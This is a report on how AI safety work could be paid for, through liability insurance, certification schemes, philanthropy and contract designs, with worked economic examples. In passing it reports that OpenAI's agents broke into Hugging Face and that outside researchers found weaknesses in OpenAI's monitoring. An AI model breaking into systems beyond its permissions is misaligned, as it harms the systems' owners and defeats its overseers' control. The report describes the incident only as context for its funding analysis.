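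For insurance to make developers safer, insurers must be able to estimate the risk and pay the losses, the law must hold the developer liable for the harm, and the buyers must not be mainly the worst risks. Everyday AI faults, such as a chatbot that misstates a company's refund policy, come fairly close to meeting these conditions. Insurance brokers expect existing professional, general and cyber policies to cover most of the AI faults seen so far, although few of them mention AI.

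That may change as insurers add exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. Other firms sell separate AI cover, including the start-ups Armilla, Testudo and AIUC and the established insurers Munich Re and Chubb. AIUC also publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that includes security and reliability requirements. Companies can have an agent audited against the standard and buy insurance for it, a combination similar to the testing and cover that fire insurers once offered. Trout thinks it is too early to tell whether such products make developers more careful, and notes that they cover only small and medium-sized accidents.

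Catastrophes are much harder to insure. Insurers have priced some rare disasters well once they knew to look for them. In 2017, the year of the destructive WannaCry and NotPetya cyberattacks, claims came to only 32.4% of American cyber insurance premiums. But before the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. For frontier AI, they have hardly any loss records or court decisions on which to base prices, and the Hugging Face break-in is only one case. They can still charge by the size of a developer's business and the sectors it serves, which discourages risky activity but does not reward a developer for being more careful than its rivals.

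Insurance also covers only harms that courts would make a developer pay for, which excludes slow, untraceable ones. Even for traceable harms, courts applying a negligence rule in practice compare a firm's care with normal practice in its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry may prefer to keep that standard low. Trout favours strict liability, under which a developer pays however careful it was, because legal manoeuvring then saves the insurer less.

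Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, or 0.02% of the $100 trillion catastrophe in the earlier example. The largest developers could pay such a claim themselves. Trout thought it might bankrupt OpenAI, then valued at $300 billion, but Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company was seeking investment at about $1.4 trillion. Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Competition and overconfidence distort their decisions more than the prospect of bankruptcy does. An insurer could still help by examining rare disasters that managers in a race neglect, and by charging premiums for them now.

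Another difficulty is that the firms that most need an outside check can avoid one. Trout expects AI start-ups with overconfident founders to buy too little insurance because the founders see little need for it. This is the reverse of the adverse selection that insurers usually fear, in which the customers who know they are the worst risks buy the most cover. Firms with few assets also have little reason to buy insurance. If the company with the payments agent had only $20 million to lose, its own expected loss would be $400,000 a year. Even after the discount, it would pay $900,000 for insurance, mostly to protect other people. The largest developers can insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that covers only its parent and has no reason to challenge it.

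### A shared insurer for safety research

Competing insurers underfund research for much the same reason that competing developers do. If one insurer finds a way to prevent accidents, another can use the finding to offer the same customers a lower premium. A mutual that covered the whole industry would not have this problem. If the five developers in the earlier example all belonged to one mutual, and the returns from safety research came as lower claims, each dollar the mutual spent on research would save its members two dollars.

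A joint underwriting association, in which several insurers share a risk that none would take alone, would also keep more of the benefit. But Trout expects it to charge more than a mutual and probably to spend less on prevention. Either might fund tests for dangerous capabilities or ways of controlling untrustworthy agents, but would be unlikely to fund speculative new ways of building AI, because these would not reduce claims on its members' existing products.

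A voluntary mutual would still have free riders, since a developer that stayed out could use the published research. Members would still gain by paying for the research, but only if there were at least three of them, as with the mergers considered earlier.

Trout's solution is to make insurance compulsory. The few frontier developers would have to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of cover for named catastrophes, and could not use captives (insurers they own themselves). Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of such cover, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the amount insured. Trout expects no cover to be available much above $500 million. The government would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers form a joint association if the developers did not.

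Compulsory insurance might well fund more research than a voluntary scheme, but it is coercive in the sense used here because developers could not lawfully decline it. Developers could voluntarily form a mutual insurer, though they would have to comply with competition law. Nuclear operators formed theirs only after an accident.

### Certification in return for legal protection

Another way to attract developers is to offer them something in return for accepting oversight. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that a government commission should license several private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers every year. Developers could choose whether to take part and which body to use, and those that passed their audits would be protected from tort claims over other people's misuse of their models.

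If a fraudster used a certified model to rob people, for example, the victims could sue the fraudster but not the developer. The developer would remain liable for what its own systems did, so the protection would not cover the Hugging Face break-in. The developer would also lose the protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose operators do not pay for frauds that people commit by phone. He also argues that judges and juries without technical knowledge would otherwise set the first AI safety standards, in whatever cases came to court. The telephone comparison is imperfect because a developer can train a model to refuse many harmful requests, while a telephone company has no similar way to stop a fraudulent call. Making developers liable for misuse could therefore lead them to build better safeguards.

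The state would issue the licences and provide the reward, an exemption from its own liability law. Developers would choose to take part, but victims of misuse would lose a right to sue without their consent. Full protection would also weaken insurance, since an insurer that never had to pay for misuse would have no reason to check for it. Ball suggests some softer versions, including one that would give full protection only for incidents below a set size, such as $500 million in property damage.

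In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman argue for a similar system of independent verification organisations. Freedman heads Fathom, which promotes the idea and had Ball as a fellow when he wrote his proposal, so the two endorsements are not independent. Hadfield and Freedman argue that companies have the technical knowledge to test AI but no democratic authority to decide which risks the public should bear. The government would therefore set goals on matters such as biological risk and child safety, and license the organisations, which would design and run the tests.

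Hadfield and Freedman point to an Ohio bill under which a court would presume that a verified developer had taken reasonable care. A victim could still win by proving otherwise, so insurers would still have a reason to care about misuse. They also suggest that governments could admit only verified developers to their markets, but that would make the opt-in scheme mandatory.

California has adopted a voluntary version. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the governor approved the law on 9 September 2026. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes it as a flexible framework for independent assessments of AI systems, with rules on the assessors' expertise. It takes effect in January 2027. Trout had questioned the need for an earlier version of the bill, because a private market in insurance and quality checks for everyday AI faults was already forming.

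### Whether certifiers would compete on leniency

If developers choose and pay their certifiers, a strict certifier may lose business to a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had the same incentive to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that issued mortgage securities paid for the ratings.

Under Ball's proposed solution, the commission could revoke a certifier's licence if it found that the certifier had ignored violations. All the developers that the certifier had approved would then lose their legal protection, so a careful developer would have reason to avoid a certifier that also approved careless ones.

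How well this works depends on how often the commission catches lax certifiers. Suppose a lenient certifier saves a developer $20 million a year in testing and delay, and legal protection is worth $1 billion to the developer. If the chance of revocation is 1% a year, the expected loss is $10 million and the developer will choose the lenient certifier. A 5% chance raises the expected loss to $50 million, which is enough to deter it. Officials may also hesitate to revoke a licence if that would expose several of the country's leading AI companies to lawsuits at once, including some that had done nothing wrong.

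Rules on independence could reduce certifiers' conflicts of interest. Ball suggests requiring certifiers' staff to sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many staff come from the industry. CIO Dive reports that California's governor signed a companion law, AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity. Even with these rules, the developer still chooses and pays the certifier.

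Certification tied to insurance reduces that conflict, because an insurer that approves an unsafe system may have to pay for a resulting accident. But insurers compete for customers and sometimes underprice risk to win them. They also have no financial reason to be strict about catastrophes that their policies exclude.

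## Philanthropy

Insurers have little reason to fund speculative research, and customers will not pay much for methods that mainly protect strangers. Donors can fund both because a gift does not have to earn a return. How much donors add depends partly on how they respond to one another's gifts.

### Why people give, and how one gift displaces another

A purely altruistic donor cares how much of a public good exists and not who paid for it. Peter Warr worked out some consequences of this in 1983, and Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian extended them in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986). Suppose donor *i* has wealth *w*ᵢ, gives *g*ᵢ and keeps *x*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ. If *G* is the sum of everyone's gifts, the donor chooses *g*ᵢ to maximise:

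*U*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *G*)

Another person's gift raises *G* at no cost to a donor, so it has the same effect as extra wealth. The donor will usually want to keep part of that gain by giving less.

In a simple example, two donors, Ana and Ben, have $90 million each, and each one's satisfaction is the money they keep (*x*) multiplied by the total both give (*G*). Each does best by giving half the difference between $90 million and the other's gift. They end up giving $30 million each, or $60 million in total, although both would be better off if each gave $45 million. If Ana instead commits to $40 million, Ben cuts his gift to $25 million. The total rises by only $5 million because Ben gives $5 million less in response to Ana's extra $10 million.

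Warr's most surprising result is that moving wealth between donors can leave their total giving unchanged. If $10 million moves from Ben to Ana, she gives $40 million and he gives $20 million, so the total stays at $60 million and each still keeps $60 million. A government that taxed them both and spent the money on the same good would also achieve nothing if it took less from each than that person was already giving. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian showed that the total can rise if the money comes from people who were giving nothing.

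James Andreoni argued in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990) that donors also enjoy the act of giving, which he called a warm glow. Their own gift then enters the formula separately:

*U*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *G*, *g*ᵢ)

Another person's gift is now an imperfect substitute for the donor's own. Suppose each donor's satisfaction is *x* · *G*^½ · *g*^¼. Ana and Ben again start by giving $30 million each, but when Ana raises her gift to $40 million, Ben cuts his by only about $1.8 million.

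The evidence suggests that government funding displaces some private donations, though estimates of how much vary widely. In a 1993 laboratory experiment, Andreoni taxed players to pay for a public good, and they cut their own gifts by about 72 cents for each dollar of tax. Bruce Kingma found that donors to American public radio stations gave only about 13.5 cents less for each dollar the stations received from government. Andreoni and Abigail Payne's *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?* (2011) studied more than 8,000 charities and found that a government grant displaced about 75% of its value in donations, almost entirely because charities that won grants put less effort into fundraising. A safety organisation with one generous backer may similarly stop looking for others.

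### The March of Dimes and the polio vaccine

Franklin Roosevelt, whose legs polio had paralysed, founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in January 1938. The entertainer Eddie Cantor asked radio listeners to post dimes to the White House and called the appeal the March of Dimes. About 2.68 million dimes ($268,000) arrived. By 1945 the Foundation was raising nearly $20 million a year, mostly in small sums that volunteers collected in cinemas and on doorsteps.

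Pure altruism cannot easily explain these donations. A dime made no noticeable difference to polio research, and a donor who cared only about the result could have left the giving to everyone else. The Foundation made giving public and sociable, and its local chapters kept half of the money to care for patients nearby. Donors who feared that their own children would catch polio were therefore also paying for something close to insurance. Between 1938 and 1955 the Foundation spent $233 million on patient care, far more than it spent on the vaccine.

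The research money paid for several steps that no single laboratory would have completed alone. The Foundation supported John Enders, Thomas Weller and Frederick Robbins, who reported in 1949 that they had grown the virus in non-nerve tissue. This made large-scale vaccine production feasible. The Foundation also paid several universities to find out how many types of the virus existed. Jonas Salk's laboratory in Pittsburgh took part in that work, then used Foundation grants to develop a vaccine from killed virus.

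In 1954 the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis spent about $7.5 million on a trial of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine involving some 1.8 million schoolchildren. It left the evaluation to Thomas Francis of the University of Michigan, who insisted on independence. In the areas where neither families nor doctors knew which children had received the vaccine, Francis counted 33 cases of paralytic polio among about 200,000 vaccinated children and 115 among a similar number given a placebo. The Foundation had already committed about $9 million to buy doses, so vaccination could begin as soon as Francis announced the results in April 1955. American polio cases fell from nearly 58,000 in 1952 to about 5,500 in 1957.

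The polio vaccine was a best-shot good, because one success was enough and nobody held a patent on it, but donors had much less control over safe manufacture, which was a weakest-link good. Within weeks of the vaccine's release, batches from Cutter Laboratories that contained live virus had paralysed about 200 people and killed ten, and federal officials tightened their supervision of manufacturers.

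Donors to AI safety can likewise fund a discovery that everyone then uses. But Francis could count paralysed children after a single summer, whereas nobody can yet run a trial that shows whether an alignment method will work on systems more capable than today's. AI safety also has far fewer contributors than the March of Dimes, which had millions.

### Who pays for AI safety

The largest private funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It researches and recommends grants for Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The news site Observer puts Good Ventures' assets at about $10 billion. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the organisation committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training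 people and setting up organisations), and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Commitments may cover several years, so annual spending is probably lower.

Part of the August money went to Resolution, a new non-profit that researches alignment. Resolution says its grant is worth up to $160 million, of which $108 million is certain and $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Redwood was one of the organisations that OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The weaknesses that Redwood and METR found in OpenAI's monitoring are among the clearer results of donated money, because OpenAI could act on them.

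Most other evidence of results concerns people's careers rather than safety. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* describes a training programme, MATS, which takes around 100 scholars a year and reports that over 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. The programme admits only 4–7% of applicants, so many of its scholars might have found such jobs without it. Comparing alumni with applicants who narrowly missed a place would give better evidence of the programme's effect.

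Several smaller funders also give to AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, planned to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026, using a formal procedure to combine the judgements of several advisers. Schmidt Sciences, set up by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, has a $10 million programme for basic research on AI safety. The AI Safety Fund, a joint fund of developers and philanthropies, started with over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

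### The OpenAI Foundation's billion dollars

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit at the head of OpenAI, could become a much larger funder. It gave away only about $7.6 million in 2024, but received a 26% stake in the company when OpenAI reorganised in 2025. The stake was worth around $130 billion in March 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). That month the Foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, announced that it would invest at least $1 billion over the following year.

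Only a small part of that sum is for AI safety in the sense used here. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor 2026) lists four areas: life sciences, jobs and the economy, community programmes and "AI resilience". The AI resilience area began with biosecurity, the effect of AI on children, and model safety. The model-safety money is meant for independent testing, industry standards and basic research.

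A few months later the Foundation had added cybersecurity to the resilience programme. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, wrote that the Foundation was completing more than $130 million in resilience grants, compared with a first $100 million for life sciences. He did not break down the $130 million, but an equal split among the programme's four parts would give model safety about $33 million, or roughly 3% of the planned billion. The Foundation's other giving includes $50 million to help 163 community non-profits, including local charities, arts groups and newsrooms, explore uses of AI (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026).

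The Foundation has said it is well on its way to its $1 billion target, which is under 1% of the value of its stake. It has also promised $25 billion in the longer term for curing diseases and AI resilience. Neither commitment includes a figure for model safety.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, pools government, company and philanthropic money in a research fund. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the first grants in February 2026, to 60 projects in eight countries. The fund then stood at over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Other backers included Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and public research agencies in Britain, Canada and Australia. A second round was due to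 open that summer.

If the whole sum went to those 60 projects, the average would be about £450,000 each. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, and that some also get computing resources and expert advice. The projects cover fields such as cryptography, game theory and computational complexity. It is too soon to judge the fund by its findings.

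OpenAI's reasons for contributing fit the theory of displacement quite well. When it announced the gift, OpenAI argued that laboratories have no particular advantage over outsiders in many kinds of research. Developers do have an advantage in research that needs the newest models and large amounts of computing, and they have commercial reasons to do some of it themselves. A donor who pays for work that a developer would have done anyway mainly saves the developer money. Donors therefore add most by funding theoretical work with no early use in a product, or tests whose results a developer might prefer not to publish.

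Taxpayers supplied part of the £27 million, so the fund is only partly voluntary. OpenAI's share is about a fifth.

### Donated money and capability spending

The table compares the main sources. The amounts cover different periods and should not be read as a set of yearly budgets.

| Funder | Where the money comes from | Latest amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | Over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
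| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mainly Tallinn | $20–40 million planned in 2026 | Mostly organisations working on catastrophic risk |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million programme | Basic safety research |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its 26% stake in OpenAI | Over $130 million in resilience grants | Model safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity and young people |
| Alignment Project | Governments, companies and charities | £27 million (about $34 million) | Alignment research |

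Coefficient Giving accounts for more than four-fifths of the total, even if all the OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants count as safety funding. Its commitments have grown about sixfold in two years, so older complaints that only a few hundred million dollars a year go to AI safety are out of date.

Spending on AI capability is still far larger than philanthropic spending on safety. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, around 30 times what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety that year. The Information reported that OpenAI's research and development cost $6.7 billion in the first half of 2025, about 19 times Coefficient Giving's commitments for the whole year. OpenAI's figures include its own safety research, so the comparison somewhat overstates the gap. Equal spending would also not be the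 right target, because a mathematician working on alignment theory costs much less than a training run.

A shortage of people who can do the work may limit donors before a shortage of money does. Resolution will receive part of its grant only if it can hire enough people. If several funders compete for the same few researchers, much of the extra money may go into higher salaries, and projects will take staff from one another. Coefficient Giving has launched Project Tailwind, a programme to encourage new organisations, and says it will put impact ahead of giving out money where the two conflict.

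### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

In February 2022 the FTX Future Fund announced it would give at least $100 million that year, and perhaps up to $1 billion, to projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including work on AI safety. The money came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By the end of June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

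FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that it would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Some organisations lost money they had planned to spend on salaries, and others had to consider returning money they had received. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several projects, agreed to pay the bankruptcy estate about $27 million.

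Displacement works in reverse when a donor disappears, because other donors give more. In the earlier example, if Ana's gift fell to nothing, Ben would raise his from $30 million to $45 million, replacing half of what was lost. Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees affected by FTX's collapse, but its own assets were falling in value and it became more selective in its other grants. Most of the affected grantees had no comparable third donor to turn to.

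Moskovitz and Tuna's wealth is much better established than Bankman-Fried's was, and nothing suggests a similar fraud. But the field depends on them more than it ever did on FTX. A change of mind, a market crash or a legal dispute at one foundation could close several organisations at once. If that foundation misjudged which research is promising, the mistake would also affect most of the field. Resolution plans to seek money from a mix of sources once it has shown some success, but is starting with Coefficient Giving alone.

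### Donors who own the companies under study

Much of the money that might reduce this dependence would come from AI companies. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, projects that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares. Stan notes that the figure is modelled and that the news site The Next Web has not independently verified the expectations behind it. The projection covers giving to all causes, but even 2.5% of it would be $1 billion a year.

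Anthropic's plans show how large and undefined this philanthropic money is. Its seven co-founders have all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which came to about $21 billion in total at the estimate of $3.7 billion each that Fortune (2026) cited in January. The company also matches shares that employees pledge to charity, and about half of its employees take part, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*.

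On 18 October 2026 Anthropic also announced a Public Benefit Fund, which would receive 5% of its shares. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose by 50% above an undisclosed baseline. The fund, the founders' pledges and the matching scheme would together dedicate roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares to public purposes. Shareholders still had to approve the plan.

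Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, but has not yet committed any of them to safety research. The uses it mentioned were gifts to non-profits, payments to particular groups of people and help for workers whom AI displaces. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* reports that the company will keep its own safety research inside the business because that work also has commercial value. Anthropic had not said who would govern the fund, when it would pay out or how the company would measure the 50% rises in its value that increase the fund's stake. After a tripling in value, the fund would own 13% of the company if each rise were measured from the baseline value, but only 9% if each were measured from the value at the previous step.

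A donor that owns part of an AI company has a conflict of interest. If independent testing uncovered a fault that took 1% off OpenAI's value, the OpenAI Foundation's stake would lose about $1.3 billion, more than it planned to give away in a year. The Foundation describes itself as a separate non-profit that operates independently, but Taylor has also chaired OpenAI since 2023, and Wojciech Zaremba, who runs the resilience programme, co-founded the company. Anthropic's fund would have even weaker formal separation from the company. The Business Times' *Anthropic to shift some shares into new ‘public good’ fund* describes it as a limited liability company that Anthropic would own outright, though the fund could not use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political gifts.

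The older donors have ties to the companies too. Tallinn and Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, hoping to influence its approach to safety. OpenAI later became a leading developer in the AI race, which much of today's safety giving tries to make less dangerous.

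One remedy is to have someone other than the donor choose the projects. Business Today quotes OpenAI as saying that its gift to the Alignment Project does not create a new selection process "nor influence the existing process". The AI Security Institute chooses the grants and another organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, administers OpenAI's contribution, so OpenAI cannot veto a proposal that might embarrass it. The separation is incomplete, though, because the project's advisory board includes Zico Kolter, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and a scientist from Google DeepMind.

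Even with an independent selection panel, the company decides whether to give again. Researchers who expect to need another grant, or who hope for a job at the company, may avoid awkward subjects without being asked. Receiving several years of funding in advance reduces this pressure, as does having funders with different interests. Redwood already had a grant from Coefficient Giving, so it could investigate OpenAI's agents without needing OpenAI's approval to stay open.

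If AI companies listed on the stock market, donors who hold their shares could sell them more easily and become less dependent on the companies. A foundation that sold most of its AI shares and invested the proceeds elsewhere could fund research critical of AI companies without losing money when the findings were bad for them. It could also keep paying its grantees if an accident lowered AI share prices.

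## Contracts and matching formulas for pooling contributions

Ana and Ben, the two donors in the earlier example, would both have been better off giving $45 million than $30 million, but neither could count on the other to do so. A contract can make one person's payment depend on what others pay, and a matching formula can add money from a common pool to each gift. The designer of such a scheme usually needs to know what the project is worth to each participant, but participants have a reason to mislead the designer if their answers determine what they pay.

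### Charging each person what the good is worth

In 1919 the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed that each user of a public good should pay a personal price equal to what one more unit is worth to that user. In the earlier example of five developers, at the best level of spending, the next dollar of research returns 20 cents to each developer, so each one's Lindahl price is 20 cents per dollar of research. At that price every developer wants the same amount of research, and the five payments cover its cost. A developer that gained twice as much from the last dollar as the others would pay twice their price.

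But developers charged in this way would understate what they gain. Samuelson concluded for this reason that no decentralised pricing system could determine the best level of a public good, as Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) recounts.

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, which three economists developed in separate papers between 1961 and 1973, removes the incentive to lie. A participant's report helps decide whether the project goes ahead, but the amount they pay depends only on what the others report.

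For example, three developers are considering a shared suite of safety tests that costs $9 million. It is worth $6 million to A and $2 million each to B and C, or $10 million in total. They build it if their reported values add up to at least $9 million, and each then pays the cost minus the sum of the other two reports. A pays $5 million, because B and C reported $4 million between them. If A claims $5.5 million, it still pays $5 million. If it claims $4 million, the total falls to $8 million and the suite is not built, although it would have left A $1 million better off. Exaggerating does not help either. If the suite were really worth only $4 million to A, claiming $6 million would make A pay $5 million for it.

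B and C pay $1 million each, so the three payments total $7 million, which is $2 million less than the project costs. In another version, all three pay an equal share of the cost, and anyone whose report changes the decision also pays for the loss this causes the others. B and C each pay $3 million for something worth $2 million to each of them, so together they lose $2 million. Without A's report, the project would not have been built, so A pays that $2 million on top of its share.

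| Developer | Value of the suite | Payment in the first version | Payment in the equal-share version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 million | $1 million less than its value: $5 million | $5 million |
| B | $2 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| C | $2 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| Total (the suite costs $9 million) | $10 million | $7 million | $11 million |

The equal-share version collects $2 million too much, and the group cannot just hand the surplus back. If B received part of A's extra payment, B could increase A's payment by understating how much it values the suite. B and C would also refuse to join if they had the choice. In the 1970s Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that no rule can always make honest reporting each member's best strategy, choose the efficient project and balance its budget.

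The rule is also open to collusion. If B and C both claim $5 million in the first version, nobody has to pay anything, and an outsider would have to provide the whole $9 million.

### Why voluntary funding fails in large groups

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied yes-or-no decisions that need everyone's agreement. They assumed that each person's value is private and independent of the others' values. They proved that, under very mild further conditions, the probability that the group makes an efficient decision to go ahead falls to zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows that going ahead is efficient.

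Suppose a public good for 10,000 people costs $10 a head. Each person has an even chance of valuing it at $30 or at nothing, and nobody else can tell which. The average value will almost certainly be close to $15, so the good is worth having. People who value it at nothing will not pay, so the others would have to pay about $20 each.

But a person who values the good at $30 can pretend to be indifferent and pay nothing. By pretending, she loses the good only if her report would have decided whether the group got it. Under any rule, the average chance of that is at most about 0.8%, so on average she will pay no more than 0.8% of $30, or 24 cents. The group can then afford the good at most 1.2% of the time. With ten people, the same calculation gives a maximum of 37%.

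This result is a strong argument against asking the general public to pay for AI safety through a voluntary contract. It is a much weaker argument against a contract among five developers, because they are few and each can make a reasonable guess at what the others gain. The argument is also weaker for a club good, such as a private collection of incident reports, because the group can exclude people who do not pay, and anyone who pretends to be indifferent to the good loses access to it.

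### Assurance contracts

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, separates two reasons people don't contribute to a public good. In his example, a town needs a dike six feet high to hold back a river. Residents may stay at home to free ride on the others, or because they expect too few people to turn up, which would waste their own work.

An assurance contract is a pledge that binds only if enough others make it too, which addresses the fear of wasted effort. For example, a mayor can promise that work on a dike will start only if enough residents come to the town hall to finish it. Crowdfunding sites similarly return everyone's money if a project misses its target. Assurance contracts can also cover commitments other than money, such as an AI developer's pledge to slow down if its rivals do.

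Free riding remains possible as long as the contract can succeed without a particular person. The mayor could prevent free riding by requiring every resident to sign, but then each has to believe that all the others will. With 25 residents, Tabarrok counts more than 33 million equilibria, and the town gets its dike in only one of them. If signing takes even a little effort, only two equilibria are left, one in which everybody signs and one in which nobody does.

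Refunds help somewhat in practice. In *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (2002), John List and David Lucking-Reiley varied the fundraising letters that a university sent to 3,000 households. Promising refunds if the campaign missed its goal increased contributions by 20%. Announcing that the university already had 67% of the money, instead of 10%, increased them nearly sixfold. In the example of Ana and Ben, a large early gift displaced other gifts, but here the campaign had a fixed target, so the early money probably attracted gifts by making success more likely.

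### Paying people whose contract fails

Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract adds a payment to everyone who accepted if the contract fails. For example, five developers might each value a shared test suite at $3 million. The suite costs $10 million, and an organiser asks each developer for $2.2 million. If any of them refuses, the contract fails, nobody pays for the suite, and the organiser gives $0.1 million to each developer that accepted.

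If the other four developers accept, the fifth gains $0.8 million by accepting, which is the $3 million value minus the price. If any of them refuses, the fifth gains $0.1 million by accepting. It gains nothing by refusing in either case. Accepting is therefore each developer's best choice, whatever it expects the others to do, which economists call a dominant strategy. All five accept, so the organiser pays no bonus and keeps $1 million after building the suite. Competing organisers would push the price down towards $2 million.

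The weakness is that all five developers must accept. If one refused, out of stubbornness or because it valued the suite at less than the price, the others would get no suite and the organiser would have to pay $0.4 million in bonuses. A cautious organiser might therefore require only four acceptances and ask for $2.6 million each, which would still cover the cost. The table shows what one developer gains under this contract.

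| Number of other developers that accept | Gain from accepting | Gain from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Four | $0.4 million | $3 million |
| Three | $0.4 million | Nothing |
| Two or fewer | $0.1 million | Nothing |

Now a developer that expects the other four to accept does much better by refusing, because it gets the suite without paying. The contract can still work if four developers accept and one refuses. But every developer would prefer to be the one that refuses, and the contract doesn't specify which one that is.

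If the developers cannot agree, each may in effect choose at random. Suppose they all accept with the same probability, set so that none would gain by changing its own choice. Each then accepts about 51% of the time, and the contract succeeds only 19% of the time. Without the $0.1 million bonus, each would accept 38% of the time and the contract would succeed 7% of the time. The bonus therefore makes success more likely but no longer removes free riding.

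Tabarrok points out that the problem disappears if the organiser can withhold the good from those who refuse. A developer that turned down a private test suite would gain nothing in any row of the table, so accepting would be best at any threshold. Publishing the suite would do more for safety, since smaller developers and outside researchers could use it, but it would also allow free riding again.

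The organiser must also judge how much people value the good. Tabarrok works through a case in which each person's valuation is private and valuations are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. In a large group, the most profitable contract then succeeds only half the time, even if the good costs nothing to make. When he instead assumes 100 people whose valuations cluster around the average, the contract succeeds more than 99% of the time.

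Tabarrok expected the organiser's profit in the evenly spread case to grow in proportion to the size of the group. But his profit formula includes the probability that exactly the required number accept, which falls as the group grows, so a group 100 times larger yields only about ten times the profit. The blog post *Scaling Laws for Dominant Assurance Contracts* argues that such contracts cannot raise much money when it is hard to identify many people who value the good above some minimum. Tabarrok was more hopeful in Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), where he suggested, contrary to Hume, that private contracts might supply bridges, harbours and canals, though perhaps not armies.

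### Refund bonuses in the laboratory

Robertas Zubrickas later proposed a bonus in proportion to the amount each person pledges. In theory, the project always gets its money if the bonuses total no more than its net value. Cason and Zubrickas (2017) ran the first laboratory test of the idea in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, and called the results promising but initial. In a later experiment, they found that bonuses also substantially raised the success rate when people could choose among several projects.

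Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, imitated a crowdfunding site more closely. They put students at Purdue University in groups of ten and gave each group two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. The computer gave each student a private value between 20 and 100, so a group's values added up to 600 on average. Students could pledge as often as they liked and saw one another's pledges immediately. If the group reached the target, all ten received their values whether or not they had pledged. If it fell short, they got their pledges back, in some campaigns with a 20% bonus.

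| Bonus after a failed campaign | Campaigns that reached the target | Average shortfall in failed campaigns | Average bonus cost over all campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 of 170 (43.5%) | 86 | 0 |
| 20% of all pledges | 133 of 220 (60.5%) | 29 | 21 |
| 20% of pledges made in the first minute | 154 of 230 (67.0%) | 50 | 13 |

Both kinds of bonus significantly increased success, though the difference in success between them could easily be chance. The bonus for early pledges clearly cost less. When students could earn a bonus at any time, many waited until the last seconds to see what others would do, and some groups then narrowly missed the target. Groups had raised an average of 234 of the 300 by the halfway point when only early pledges earned a bonus, compared with about 165 in the other two versions.

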